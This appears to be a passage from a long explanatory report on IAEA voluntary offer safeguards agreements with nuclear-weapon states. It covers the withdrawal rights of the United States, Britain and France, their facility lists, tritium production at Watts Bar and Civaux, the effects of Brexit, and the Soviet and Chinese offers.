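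The IAEA chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect and tells the United States. It can later drop them or pick others. The United States cannot veto a choice, but it can ask for consultations if it thinks the inspectors are concentrating too much on particular plants. The two sides must also agree on how selection will avoid favouring one American company over a similar competitor.

Selection starts a fixed procedure:

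- The operator fills in a questionnaire describing the plant's layout and the flow of material through it.

- The United States sends an initial report on all nuclear material there, within thirty days of the end of the month in which the IAEA made its choice.

- The two sides negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out where inspectors may go and what they will measure. They must try to finish the arrangements within ninety days.

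- The IAEA does not have to wait for the attachment. It may begin ad hoc inspections at once to check the initial report.

From then on, inspectors must use the same procedures as at a similar plant in a state without nuclear weapons. The State Department considered this essential to the offer. A German fuel company would have gained nothing from an American rival's inspections if they had been a formality. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, explains in *IAEA Safeguards* that American officials can shield sensitive activities or components from view during a visit, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to supply the necessary data in some other way.

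### Taking material out

The American agreement differs most from an ordinary one in the state's right to withdraw material. Under Article 12, the United States may take material out of a selected facility and send it to a place that is not on the list. Safeguards on the material end when it leaves. The United States must notify the IAEA in advance, but the article sets no minimum notice, requires no reason and gives the IAEA no say in the decision.

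The United States may send material it takes out of safeguards to a weapons plant. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains that the offer does not limit how the United States may use its nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons that takes material out of safeguards for submarine fuel, by contrast, must keep it out of weapons.

The United States can also remove a whole facility from the list. If the IAEA has selected that facility, the advance notice must state the date and the quantity and composition of the material inside. In exceptional circumstances the United States can skip the advance notice. The agreement lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT, but it can be terminated on six months' notice if the two sides cannot agree on changes that either wants. A government that wanted to leave quickly would have little reason to terminate the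 agreement, because it could remove every facility from the list by letter.

As worded, the agreement also lets the United States move material from a selected facility to a weapons plant without notice of withdrawal, by first sending it to a listed but unselected facility. Article 12 requires advance notice only when material goes from a selected facility to an unlisted place. A transfer to a listed but unselected facility appears in the next monthly report as an ordinary shipment, and safeguards do not follow the material. The IAEA's remedy would be to select the second facility as well, if it did so in time.

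Other rules restrict what the United States may do with some of this material. Article 22 requires it to keep under safeguards at least as much material, of equivalent composition, as its older agreements with the IAEA would have covered. Foreign suppliers of uranium often require that it be used only for peaceful purposes. Since 1983 an American statute, the Hart-Simpson amendment, has banned the use of fissile material from commercial reactors in nuclear weapons. That ban is stricter than anything in the voluntary offer, but Congress could repeal it without consulting the IAEA.

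### What the inspectors can conclude

Article 28 gives the objective as the timely detection of withdrawals "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Suppose a selected vault holds 500 kg of plutonium. If the United States notifies the IAEA on Monday and moves 100 kg to a bomb factory on Tuesday, inspectors confirm that 400 kg remain and find no violation. If it moves the same 100 kg to an unlisted civilian laboratory without notice, it has broken the agreement. The inspectors check whether the United States gave notice, but not what it does with the plutonium afterwards.

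If the United States breached the agreement, the IAEA's Board could call on it to remedy the breach. If it did not, the Board could report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

American agencies have sometimes made the inspections sound more informative than this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page for the public, states that the IAEA also confirms that a facility serves only its declared peaceful purpose. Article 28 does not give the IAEA that job. An inspector who found no unexplained loss could fairly say that the safeguarded material had stayed where it was, and therefore had not gone into a warhead. That finding is useful, but it covers one building and not the country's other plutonium, and it holds only until the next notice of withdrawal.

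The same procedures would work for a state that wanted to prove that certain stocks were staying out of weapons, as long as it never used its right to withdraw material. That right hardly matters for parity between companies, because a fuel plant bears the same burden of inspection whether or not its government could lawfully send the uranium to the military.

### The lighter selection

Australia and several other states also wanted every listed plant to carry some burden, even if inspectors never came routinely. The first idea was that all the unselected facilities would submit design information, keep accounts and send in reports. The IAEA was afraid that this would swamp its staff with paper from hundreds of plants. So the negotiators let the agency choose the plants for this lighter treatment too, and put the rules in a protocol attached to the agreement. (The Additional Protocol is a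 separate and much later document.)

| What a facility owes under the 1977 agreement | Listed only | Selected under the protocol | Selected for full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visits to check the design | No | Yes, with a week's notice | Yes |
| Accounts and regular reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Routine inspections and independent measurements | No | No | Yes |

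The item in the bottom row greatly affects what the IAEA knows. Under the protocol, the IAEA receives a plant's monthly figures and can check whether they add up, but it takes no samples and weighs nothing, so it would not catch an operator whose false books agreed with each other. It might catch such an operator by comparing a reported shipment with the customer's records, if the customer is in a country that the IAEA inspects.

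The protocol still has a practical use, because it lets the IAEA keep a plant partly prepared for full safeguards at very little cost. Its rules treat the design information as preparation for full safeguards, and if the IAEA later selects the plant for them, the existing arrangements carry over as far as they fit. A plant can also move down to the protocol when its inspections end.

### The first selections and Portsmouth

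The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities in December 1980. Some held NRC licences. Others belonged to the Department of Energy, which runs both the weapons complex and civilian laboratories and needs no licence for them. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two working power reactors and one factory making reactor fuel. The first facility attachments took effect about a year later, well beyond the agreement's ninety-day target, and inspectors made ad hoc visits in the meantime. In 1982 the IAEA also selected two more fuel factories, its first choices under the protocol.

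Until 1988, the International Atomic Energy Agency picked a different fuel factory and two different reactors roughly every two years, and dropped the previous ones. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for full safeguards or under the protocol.

Rotating inspections among plants is a poor way to look for missing uranium, because inspectors lose continuity when they leave a plant, and after a few years their last measurement is of little help in judging what is there now. But it is a reasonable way to spread the burden of inspection among competitors, which is what the negotiators had asked for. Fuel factories were the right plants to concentrate on for this purpose, because fuel companies sell abroad, while power stations in America and Germany do not compete with each other.

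The Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, fitted the Australian criteria better than anything else on the list. Centrifuges separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and their design was advanced and commercially valuable. The United States listed the plant in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the following month. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls, where the centrifuges are connected in series. Surprise is valuable because an operator with notice could hide a change in the piping that let the centrifuges make highly enriched uranium.

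The United States let foreign inspectors make unannounced visits to the most sensitive part of one of its most advanced nuclear plants, although it could have refused. This is probably the best example of the offer working as Johnson had described it. This arrangement lasted less than two years. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985, and the plant came off the list after the nuclear material was removed in July.

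According to DTIRP, the IAEA selected no American facilities from 1990 to 1993 because it was short of money. Inspections resumed in 1994, after President Clinton offered to open surplus weapons material to safeguards, and this time the United States reimbursed the IAEA for them.

The payments affect how independently the IAEA selects sites for inspection. Arms Control Wonk reports that under Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, the agency's policy was to add safeguards in nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit or if a member state would pay. A state that pays for inspections at one site and not at another has some influence over which site gets them, whatever the agreement says about the IAEA's authority. In June 2013 a member of the IAEA's Board argued that such extra payments put the agency's impartiality at risk.

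### From 250 plants to one vault

Figures for the coverage of the American offer vary a good deal, mostly because people count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | Facilities on the whole list | 1980 |
| 250 | The whole list: 214 with NRC licences and 36 of the Department of Energy | 1998 |
| 249 | Entries on the NRC part of the list | 2018 |
| Close to 300 | Facilities on the whole list | 2020 |
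| More than 250 | Licensed facilities that the government had ever listed since 1980 | 2020 |
| About 20 | Facilities that the IAEA had ever selected for inspection, 12 of them licensed | 2020 |
| 4 | Licensed facilities reporting under the protocol | 2020 |
| 1 | Facilities under inspection | 2020 |

The length of the list makes the American offer look larger than it is. Of the 249 entries in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), 75 are separate storage facilities, nearly all for spent fuel, and many of these are next to a reactor that has its own entry. Twelve are power reactors that were unfinished or existed only as applications or licences, and only two of these were under construction. Several university reactors on the list have an output of five watts, about as much as a small LED bulb uses. Listing such places puts almost no burden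 on the government, since the IAEA will almost certainly never select them.

In 2020, the only place under inspection was the K-Area vault at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the Department of Energy stores surplus weapons plutonium. The agreement was designed to reassure foreign companies, but the vault has no commercial competitors, and inspectors no longer visited any American company under it.

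The four plants that reported under the protocol were the kind Australia had in mind: three fuel factories, belonging to Framatome, Westinghouse and Global Nuclear Fuel, and Urenco's centrifuge plant at Eunice, New Mexico. The unequal treatment that the Europeans complained about in 1967 has therefore returned within one company, Urenco. IAEA and Euratom inspectors visit its enrichment plants in Germany and the Netherlands, while its New Mexico plant, according to the 2020 account, sent the IAEA accounting reports.

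The usual defence of such thin coverage is that more would achieve little. Arms Control Wonk argues that inspecting one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state would usually bring little or no benefit, and that inspectors would have to cover all of a state's civilian plants to show that none were supplying its weapons programme. This is right about diversion, because a state with its own lawful weapons plants has no need to take material from a civilian fuel factory. But it is a weak answer to a company that wants its rivals to face the same paperwork and the same risk to their secrets. The IAEA could meet that complaint with four or five well-chosen inspections.

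### The Additional Protocol and its exclusion

The United States also has an Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the protocol gives the IAEA more information and lets it visit uranium mines and stores of ore concentrate, whereas the older agreement does not cover mining. It also lets inspectors enter any building at short notice at sites with a facility that the IAEA has selected.

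The new powers are weaker than they seem. Inspectors get access at short notice only to places the IAEA has selected. Environmental samples can reveal tiny traces of past nuclear work, but inspectors may take them only where the American government has specifically authorised it. In states without nuclear weapons, sampling is used to catch work that the government has hidden, but it is unlikely to do so when the government chooses the locations.

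Article 1 of the protocol contains a national security exclusion. The United States accepts the whole model text except where applying it would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. For visits near such activities, the United States may also use managed access, which means covering equipment, locking away documents or choosing the inspectors' route.

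This exclusion uses the same phrase as the 1977 agreement, but it is broader and less predictable. Under the 1977 agreement, the government decides on each facility in advance, and the result appears on a list. The protocol lets it wait until a request arrives to decide, and withhold documents or single rooms as well as whole plants. Without the exclusion, the United States could hardly have accepted the rest of the model text, because a right to look anywhere would eventually have led inspectors to a weapons site.

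### Tritium at Watts Bar

The Watts Bar power station in Tennessee is a good test of what "direct national security significance" means in practice. It belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and makes tritium for nuclear warheads while generating electricity.

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the power of a nuclear weapon. All American warheads need it to work as designed. Because about 5.5% decays every year, the military has to keep replacing it. The last reactor that made it for defence shut down in 1988, and for some years the government relied on tritium from dismantled weapons.

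The Department of Energy's draft study at first ruled out a commercial reactor as a reasonable long-term source of tritium because of concerns about civilian reactors serving military purposes, according to the Federal Register for December 1995. Cost helped to change the department's mind. Its *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998) put the investment needed for a commercial reactor at as little as $613 million, compared with $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion for a particle accelerator that could do the same job. The department chose TVA's reactors later that year, and production has run since 2003, according to GAO (2010), the audit office of Congress.

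Operators load special rods into the reactor core, where neutrons turn the lithium inside them into tritium. The Department of Energy later extracts the gas at one of its defence sites. In 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority decided to irradiate more of these rods at Watts Bar (*Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium in Commercial Light Water Reactors*, 2024). SRS Watch (2024), a campaign group, reported that the NRC had approved the increase that April.

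The 2018 edition of the list of facilities open to IAEA inspection nevertheless includes both Watts Bar reactors, their spent fuel store, and the two reactors at Sequoyah, TVA's other station approved to make tritium.

On a plain reading of Article 1, a reactor that supplies an ingredient of every American warhead should not be on the list, because it is surely "associated with" an activity of direct national security significance. The government got around this by arguing that safeguards apply to uranium, plutonium and thorium, not tritium. American diplomats asked IAEA officials in Vienna about this before the 1998 review and reported that the agency saw no legal obstacle, would not safeguard the rods or the tritium, and did not require the reactor to come off the list.

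The review recommended that any reactor chosen for the work should stay listed, partly for the sake of appearances. Since the 1980s the United States had formally supported separating civilian and military nuclear work, and no American commercial power reactor had made weapons material since the mid-1960s. The review pointed out that the separation had never been complete. TVA had long sold electricity to the plants that enriched uranium for the weapons programme, and the N Reactor at Hanford had made plutonium for bombs and steam for a power company at the same time. The Arms Control Association reported that critics said the plan would blur the distinction and damage American credibility on non-proliferation. In an interview with the Association in October 2002, Everet Beckner, a senior official in the nuclear weapons programme, denied that the policy had changed.

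The critics had a point. If Iran or South Korea made tritium for warheads in a power station, nobody in Washington would accept the argument that the work was civilian because tritium is not fissile. The comparison is not quite fair, since those countries, unlike the United States, have promised not to build warheads. But it shows that "civilian" on the American list describes what happens to a reactor's uranium and plutonium, not necessarily everything the reactor does.

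The 1998 review suggests that even this was a choice. It also considered making tritium in the Fast Flux Test Facility, a government research reactor in Washington state that was then on the list. It concluded that the government could easily declare this reactor part of the defence complex, then either remove it from the list or keep it there as "a unique exception" to the rule against defence facilities. The government might therefore have removed one reactor from the list and kept another on it, even though both made the same military product.

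The list covers the Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina "excluding areas associated with the TPBAR project". TPBARs are the tritium rods, so the project's areas in the factory are closed to the IAEA, but the reactors that irradiate the rods are open to it. The most likely reason is secrecy, since an inspector could learn how the rods work by watching someone make them, and would learn much less by counting fuel assemblies in a reactor. The entry for the Wilmington fuel factory similarly excludes work on laser enrichment, a sensitive technology with civilian uses.

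These cases are consistent if the phrase covers whatever the government thinks inspectors should not see. Under that reading, a military purpose is neither necessary nor sufficient for an exemption. This gives the government a great deal of freedom, but in the case of Watts Bar it has left more open to inspection than a strict reading would.

The openness has imposed no burden so far. The IAEA was not inspecting any American commercial power reactor in 1998, and it still was not in 2020. If it chose to inspect Watts Bar, inspectors would count the fuel assemblies and check the seals and cameras on the spent fuel. They would probably find everything in order every year, even as the station continued to supply the weapons programme. The NRC's claim that the IAEA confirms a facility's peaceful purpose would therefore be wrong at Watts Bar.

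Foreign suppliers have affected Watts Bar more than the IAEA has. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) found that the department's practice has been to make tritium only with uranium that carries no foreign peaceful-use conditions, either on the uranium itself or on the technology used to enrich it. The department therefore has to find uranium free of these conditions to fuel Watts Bar, even though the voluntary offer would let the reactors burn any uranium.

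## Britain and France under two inspectorates

In December 1967, Britain matched President Johnson's offer within two days. France followed in 1978, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. Both belonged to Euratom when they signed, so each made a three-party agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Inspectors from both organizations could then visit the same civilian plant, but not a weapons site. The agreements differ mainly in what they open to inspection. Britain offered all its nuclear material except what it excluded for national security, while France offers only the material it designates.

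The British agreement dates from September 1976 and took effect on 14 August 1978. *BREXATOM* (2019), a study of Britain's departure from Euratom, describes it as the first concluded by any nuclear-weapon state. The French agreement took effect on 12 September 1981. According to Lexploria, a database of EU law, both countries' Additional Protocols took effect on 30 April 2004.

### How the inspectorates divide the work

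Euratom does most of the safeguards work. Under the French agreement, which the IAEA published as *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978* (1981), Euratom collects design information and operators' reports, keeps central accounts, checks the figures and passes them to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings, partly by making its own measurements and observations.

A protocol to the agreement sets out how the IAEA's inspectors avoid repeating Euratom's work. They attend some of Euratom's inspections and limit themselves to observing when that is enough to meet the IAEA's objectives. They may do more if the parties have agreed to it in advance, or if something unforeseen makes it essential and urgent. They normally take samples at the same time as Euratom, from the same randomly chosen batches.

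In Britain the two organisations planned to work even more closely at sensitive plants. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979) provided for "Joint Teams" at enrichment and reprocessing plants and at plants with a lot of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A team would have no leader and would divide the tasks itself. If a task needed only one person, an inspector from either organisation could do it, and both organisations would receive identical copies of the data. Where both needed to seal a container, the team would eventually apply a single agreed seal.

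The draft estimated the inspection effort for several typical plants:

| Example plant | Euratom, inspector-days a year | IAEA, inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant handling 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 |
| Factory making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel, 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 |
| Graphite-moderated power station | 50 | 48 |

The agreements limit routine IAEA inspection of a plutonium plant to 30 days times the square root of the plant's plutonium in kilograms (its stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger). For 1,000 kg the limit is about 950 days, so the IAEA was planning to use two-thirds of it.

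The 1,300 days of joint inspection did not provide two independent checks, because if a Joint Team misread an instrument or missed a dummy container, both organisations would have the same wrong figure. The IAEA's presence mattered more as a check on Euratom. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union had complained that Euratom safeguards meant Europeans inspecting themselves. Having an IAEA inspector present, with a copy of the raw data, is a reasonable answer to that complaint.

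The IAEA also learns more about uninspected plants in Britain and France than about those in the United States. The United States has no obligations to the agency for a plant that is listed but not selected. The French agreement requires France and Euratom to keep supplying the information needed for safeguards on every listed plant, selected or not, and Britain accepted the same duty. The IAEA therefore has design information and accounts for every listed plant in both countries, although it cannot check most of the figures.

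Neither inspectorate had any role in weapons work. In 1997 a member of the Irish parliament asked whether Euratom should cover the use of nuclear energy for weapons. The government replied, in the Oireachtas' *Written Answers* (1997), that any move in that direction would need the agreement of all member states, so Britain and France could each have blocked it.

### All material, or designated material

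Under the first article of its agreement, quoted in the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), Britain accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in British facilities, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". France accepts them on the material it "will have designated", in the French text. If a new laboratory opens in Britain, its material is therefore covered unless the government excludes it for security reasons, whereas material in a new French laboratory stays outside the agreement until the government designates it.

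| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| What the offer covers | All nuclear material in the country's facilities, except for national security exclusions | Material that France designates |
| Removing a plant from the list | At any time, for national security reasons | At any time, for any reason |
| Taking material out of safeguards | For national security reasons, with advance notice | For any reason, with advance notice |
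| Who selects plants for inspection | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Stated purpose | To show that safeguards bring no commercial disadvantage | To encourage more states to accept safeguards |

Suppose a company complains that IAEA visits are slowing down its fuel factory. The French government could take the factory off the list as a favour to the company. A British government that did so would break its agreement, and the IAEA could take the dispute to arbitration. To defend the removal, ministers would have to claim a security reason, and the IAEA might well lose if they did, because the agreement does not define national security.

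The British exclusions could apply to part of a building. In Hansard (1985), a minister states that the three parties had recognised during the negotiations that inspectors would not routinely enter certain areas of some nuclear facilities. He traced this to the first article of the agreement, which covers "facilities or parts thereof". Inspectors therefore could not necessarily see all of a plant on the British list.

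France's approach creates an accounting problem, because designated material can pass through the same equipment as other material. The agreement applies safeguards to the whole mixture while the two are mixed, then divides any losses in proportion, so nobody has to trace individual atoms. If a plant processes 30 kg of designated plutonium with 70 kg of other plutonium and loses 2 kg, the designated share of the loss is 0.6 kg, and 29.4 kg stays under the agreement after separation.

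France must designate some material for safeguards if its older commitments still apply. As in the American agreement, the material under safeguards must at least match what earlier agreements with the IAEA would have covered. Britain accepted the same minimum, and the Commission's 1979 draft required the IAEA to select enough British plants to meet it. Commitments to foreign suppliers therefore limit both governments, and they also keep the IAEA from saving money by inspecting nothing.

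The difference in wording reflects the two countries' positions in the 1970s. Britain was an NPT member carrying out an offer meant to win over West Germany and Japan. France had refused to join the NPT, and the preamble to its agreement does not mention the treaty. It records only that France was ready to negotiate terms "corresponding to its situation". As a country outside the NPT, France had little reason to promise as much as Britain.

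### What Britain took out

Britain takes material out of safeguards by giving notice and then moving it. According to Hansard (1989), Euratom and the IAEA were entitled to ten days' notice unless the arrangements for a particular plant set a different period. The ten-day period is better than the American agreement, which sets no minimum notice, because it could give inspectors time to measure the material before it leaves. But neither organisation could refuse a withdrawal.

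Britain used this right often. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in the 1990s that the government had given 571 advance notices since May 1979, or about three a month. He said most fell into two groups. In one, civilian sites sent material to Ministry of Defence sites for processing and then took it back into safeguards. In the other, the material stayed at defence sites for good, but consisted of things like depleted uranium for radiation shielding or small amounts for research and analysis.

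This is only partly reassuring. A count of notices does not show how much material left, since one notice could cover a few grams or many kilograms. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and an exception could matter more than hundreds of shipments of shielding.

Temporary withdrawals are also hard to verify. Suppose a civilian site sends 50 kg of enriched uranium to a defence site and gets 49 kg back. The operator would probably say that the missing kilogram is stuck in the machinery, which may be true, but inspectors cannot go there to check. They can measure the 49 kg when it returns, but they cannot show that it is the same uranium.

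In 1983 a minister told MPs that the agreement "was not intended to provide an assurance" to other governments that civil material would stay out of defence use (Hansard, 1983). He did say that Britain could not withdraw material that a foreign supplier had restricted to civil use, and that no plutonium from the two public electricity boards' power stations had ever been withdrawn from safeguards or gone into the British defence programme. He dealt separately with plutonium that Britain had exported to the United States under a 1959 defence agreement. Those exports took place before either inspectorate had begun work in Britain, so inspectors had no records of their own to check that part of the history.

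In the Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the government promised to stop taking fissile material out of safeguards for nuclear weapons, to limit future withdrawals to small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and to publish the details. By 2017, according to the UK government, withdrawals involved only small quantities for instrument calibration, radiation detectors, analytical tracers and shielding. The list no longer included processing at defence sites, one of the main reasons for withdrawals given in the 1990s answer.

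The review changed British policy but left the right of withdrawal in the agreement, and the new agreement that Britain signed twenty years later also includes it. A future government could therefore drop the 1998 promise without breaking its agreement with the IAEA. However, it would have to give notice of the first withdrawal, and readers of the earlier published figures would see that something had changed.

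### What Brexit removed

Britain's departure from Euratom is useful evidence because Euratom's inspectorate left while the IAEA's stayed. The agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA ended at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, and a two-party agreement between Britain and the IAEA, signed in June 2018, took effect at the same moment. Britain had also promised the EU a domestic regime as effective as Euratom's and with the same coverage.

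The new text, published by the IAEA as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), largely repeats the terms of the offer. It still covers all nuclear material except material excluded for national security reasons. The IAEA still selects plants from a list, and Britain still has to report on the rest. The preamble still states that Britain wants to spare other countries a commercial disadvantage, more than fifty years after they first complained of one. A separate Additional Protocol between Britain and the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), replaced the one that had included Euratom.

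ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now sends the IAEA the accounting reports and basic design information for every facility Britain offers for safeguards. The IAEA verifies the findings of the British system, as it once verified Euratom's. The protocol that required IAEA inspectors to observe Euratom inspectors has no successor, so the IAEA may work more independently than before at the selected plants.

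The other British plants lost most of their international inspection. In 2014 Euratom's safeguards covered more than 100 facilities and other holders of nuclear material in Britain, and it carried out about 220 inspections there, which took about 1,000 person-days. Its inspectors were at Sellafield, the reprocessing and plutonium storage site in north-west England, in three weeks out of four, and visited enrichment plants monthly. In 2024 the IAEA made 37 inspections in the whole country. If these took as long on average as Euratom's had, they came to about 170 person-days, a sixth of Euratom's 2014 total.

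That comparison exaggerates the loss, because ONR also inspects plants and may well find missing material as reliably as Euratom did. But ONR is a public body checking its own country's plants, so a foreign government has less reason to trust it than inspectors who answer to the European Commission. ONR cannot replace what Euratom did by the standard of the British government's factsheet, which had described verification by international inspectorates, independent of the country concerned, as "a fundamental principle" of safeguards.

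The loss is less serious because the IAEA inspects the places where a diversion would matter most. In 2017 the plants it had selected included the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst and the parts of Sellafield that hold separated plutonium, and international inspectors still visit both. A power station with low-enriched fuel poses much less risk, and Euratom had also visited power stations less often.

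Britain is also no longer subject to the Commission's powers to punish companies and to have the Court of Justice order an inspection. The IAEA has no such powers, and its last resort is a report to the United Nations Security Council, where Britain has a veto. Parliament can give ONR strong powers over companies but can also remove them.

So only the weaker of the two international arrangements survived. Euratom's authority depended on membership, so all of it ended when Britain left, though this changed nothing for military sites. Britain could have given up IAEA inspection too, but it had good commercial reasons to keep it, because countries that sell Britain nuclear material and technology want safeguards on what they supply.

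### Three plants in France

France still has both inspectorates. In 2024 it had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection, of which the IAEA had selected three: the La Hague reprocessing plant in Normandy, the Georges Besse enrichment plant in the south, and the factory at Marcoule that makes mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium. IAEA inspectors made 10 visits, totalling 61 inspector-days.

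France has 57 power reactors, but its list has only 17 entries. Each reactor is a separate facility under the agreement's definitions, so most of them are probably missing from the list. The American list has more than 200 entries.

The IAEA has nevertheless chosen well. All three plants handle material or technology that a weapons programme would want. They also belong to an industry that sells its services abroad, and Australia wanted plants of that kind inspected. By that standard, the French selection is better than the American one of 2020, which was a single vault.

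The amount of inspection is much less impressive. La Hague separates roughly 10,000 kg of plutonium in a typical year. If the IAEA had selected the whole plant for routine inspection, the formula in the agreement would have allowed it 30 × √10,000, or 3,000 inspector-days. It spent 61 days on all three plants together. This does not breach the agreement, which sets only maximums and obliges the IAEA to spend no more time than its purpose requires. But inspectors can hardly measure more than a small part of what passes through La Hague in 61 days.

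The IAEA therefore relies on Euratom for most of what it knows about these plants. This makes sense as long as Euratom inspects them thoroughly and the IAEA can look at the inspection data. If France left Euratom as Britain did, the IAEA would have to send far more inspectors or accept the word of a French regulator.

Outsiders can judge little of this for themselves. The IAEA may publish what it learns in France only in summaries that its Board approves and France accepts. The Hiroshima for Peace project reported in 2021 that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France or Britain. This finding is reassuring, but it covers only a handful of plants, not the rest of the list or the material that France never designated.

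### Tritium at Civaux

France also plans to use a civilian power station for its weapons programme, as the United States does at Watts Bar. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, announced that the two reactors at Civaux in western France would help make tritium for nuclear warheads. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, would irradiate material containing lithium while the reactors continued to generate power. The French Atomic Energy Commission would then extract the tritium. The announced timetable put the first trials in 2025, if the nuclear safety authority approved them.

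France needs a new supply of tritium because the gas decays. It closed its last dedicated tritium reactors, at Marcoule, in 2009. A stock from that year would have shrunk to about 40% of its original size by 2025, and recycling gas from old warheads only delays the shortage. A new military reactor would be expensive, whereas the Civaux reactors already exist.

Safeguards do not cover tritium in France or in the United States. The French agreement's definition of nuclear material includes neither tritium nor lithium. The IAEA's Board can add materials to its definitions, but an addition would apply in France only if France and Euratom both accepted it. Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty does not cover tritium either.

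This gap would exist even if France were not a nuclear-weapon state. Inspectors would not count tritium in a German or Japanese reactor either, because comprehensive safeguards agreements use the same definition of nuclear material. The military exemptions affect only the uranium fuel in the Civaux reactors and the plutonium that forms in it.

If France treats the fuel as civil, Euratom's inspectors will keep accounting for it. The IAEA will inspect the fuel only if France has put Civaux on its list and the agency selects the plant. Civaux was not one of the three plants selected in 2024.

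It is debatable whether the fuel would still be in civilian use. EDF would burn the uranium for electricity anyway, and none of it would go into a warhead. But some of its neutrons would make an ingredient for warheads, which would be the reason for putting the lithium in the reactor. Under Article 77's test of declared use, EDF could probably settle the matter by declaring both purposes.

Foreign suppliers could pose a bigger obstacle, because the Commission would have to enforce any peaceful-use condition they had placed on the uranium at Civaux. France could argue that only the lithium serves a military purpose, or it could use uranium that carries no such conditions, as the United States does at Watts Bar.

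France might also want to hide the design of the lithium rods. If technicians prepared the rods in a locked workshop, France could assign the workshop to defence, which would exempt it from the Euratom regulation. Doing the same for the reactor core or the cooling pool would be harder, because inspectors need to count fuel assemblies there and might see the rods among them. France and the Commission would have to agree on how inspectors could check the fuel without learning how the rods work.

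## The Soviet and Chinese offers

The Soviet Union signed a voluntary offer agreement in February 1985, and China signed one in September 1988. Neither had private nuclear companies whose foreign rivals might complain about unequal inspection, so the argument behind the American and British offers hardly applied to them. Both made narrower promises than the United States or Britain, and in 2024 the IAEA safeguarded only three facilities across the two countries. China describes the fast reactors it is building as civilian, but they could produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

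### Why Moscow and Beijing made offers

The Soviet Union calls its offer "an act of good will" in the preamble to its agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985*, 1985). It says it wants to bring more states into the NPT, develop safeguards further and persuade more states to accept them. The preamble does not mention commercial disadvantage.

The Soviet reactors seem to have been offered partly as places to develop inspection methods, since under Article 3 the IAEA is to aim at improving its safeguards techniques. The offer was probably not meant to reassure commercial competitors. The Soviet Union sold enrichment services to western European power companies, so an offer with that purpose would have included enrichment plants, but the preamble mentions only "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors".

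A preamble is weak evidence of motive, because it contains only the reasons that both sides were willing to publish. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that embarrassment was a further reason. By late 1981 the United States, Britain and France all had agreements in force, which left the Soviet Union as the only nuclear-weapon state in the NPT without inspections. That was awkward for a government that had complained about Europeans inspecting themselves. The Soviet agreement took effect on 10 June 1985, and inspectors first visited that August, the month in which NPT members met in Geneva to review the treaty.

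China's motives are a little clearer. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and announced its offer at the agency's General Conference in September 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the offer surprised the delegates. Western diplomats there thought China wanted to increase international confidence in its ambitious nuclear power programme. China needed foreign technology for that programme and had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States two months before the offer.

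The preamble to China's agreement supports the diplomats' reading. In the French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China recalls its promises to use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes and to require IAEA safeguards on what it exports. Foreign suppliers would have wanted to hear both promises. The preamble does not mention the NPT, which China did not join until 1992.

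China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a more principled reason for the offer, describing it as part of China's effort to prevent proliferation. The two explanations could both be true. If China did want foreign reactors, it got them. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, China had 57 power reactors in October 2025, most of them based on French technology. It is hard to say how much the offer contributed, since France was keen to sell anyway.

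### What each state undertook to list

| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | June 1985 | September 1989 |
| What the state offered | Some peaceful facilities: several power stations and research reactors | Some civilian facilities, of no stated type |
| Who draws up the list | The Soviet Union | China |
| Who selects from it | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Inspection procedures | The same as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons | Those in the agreement |
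| Duration | As long as the Soviet Union belongs to the NPT | Indefinite |

Russia took over the Soviet agreement. In Russia and China, safeguards cover only the facilities that the government designates, and it may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. Neither country promised to list any particular plant, so leaving one out does not violate its agreement. The United States, by contrast, agreed to list every facility without direct national security significance, so someone who thinks an American plant is missing can cite that commitment.

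The IAEA would also find it harder to pursue a complaint. Under the American agreement, most disputes can go to arbitration, but under the Soviet and Chinese ones, a dispute goes to a tribunal only if both sides agree.

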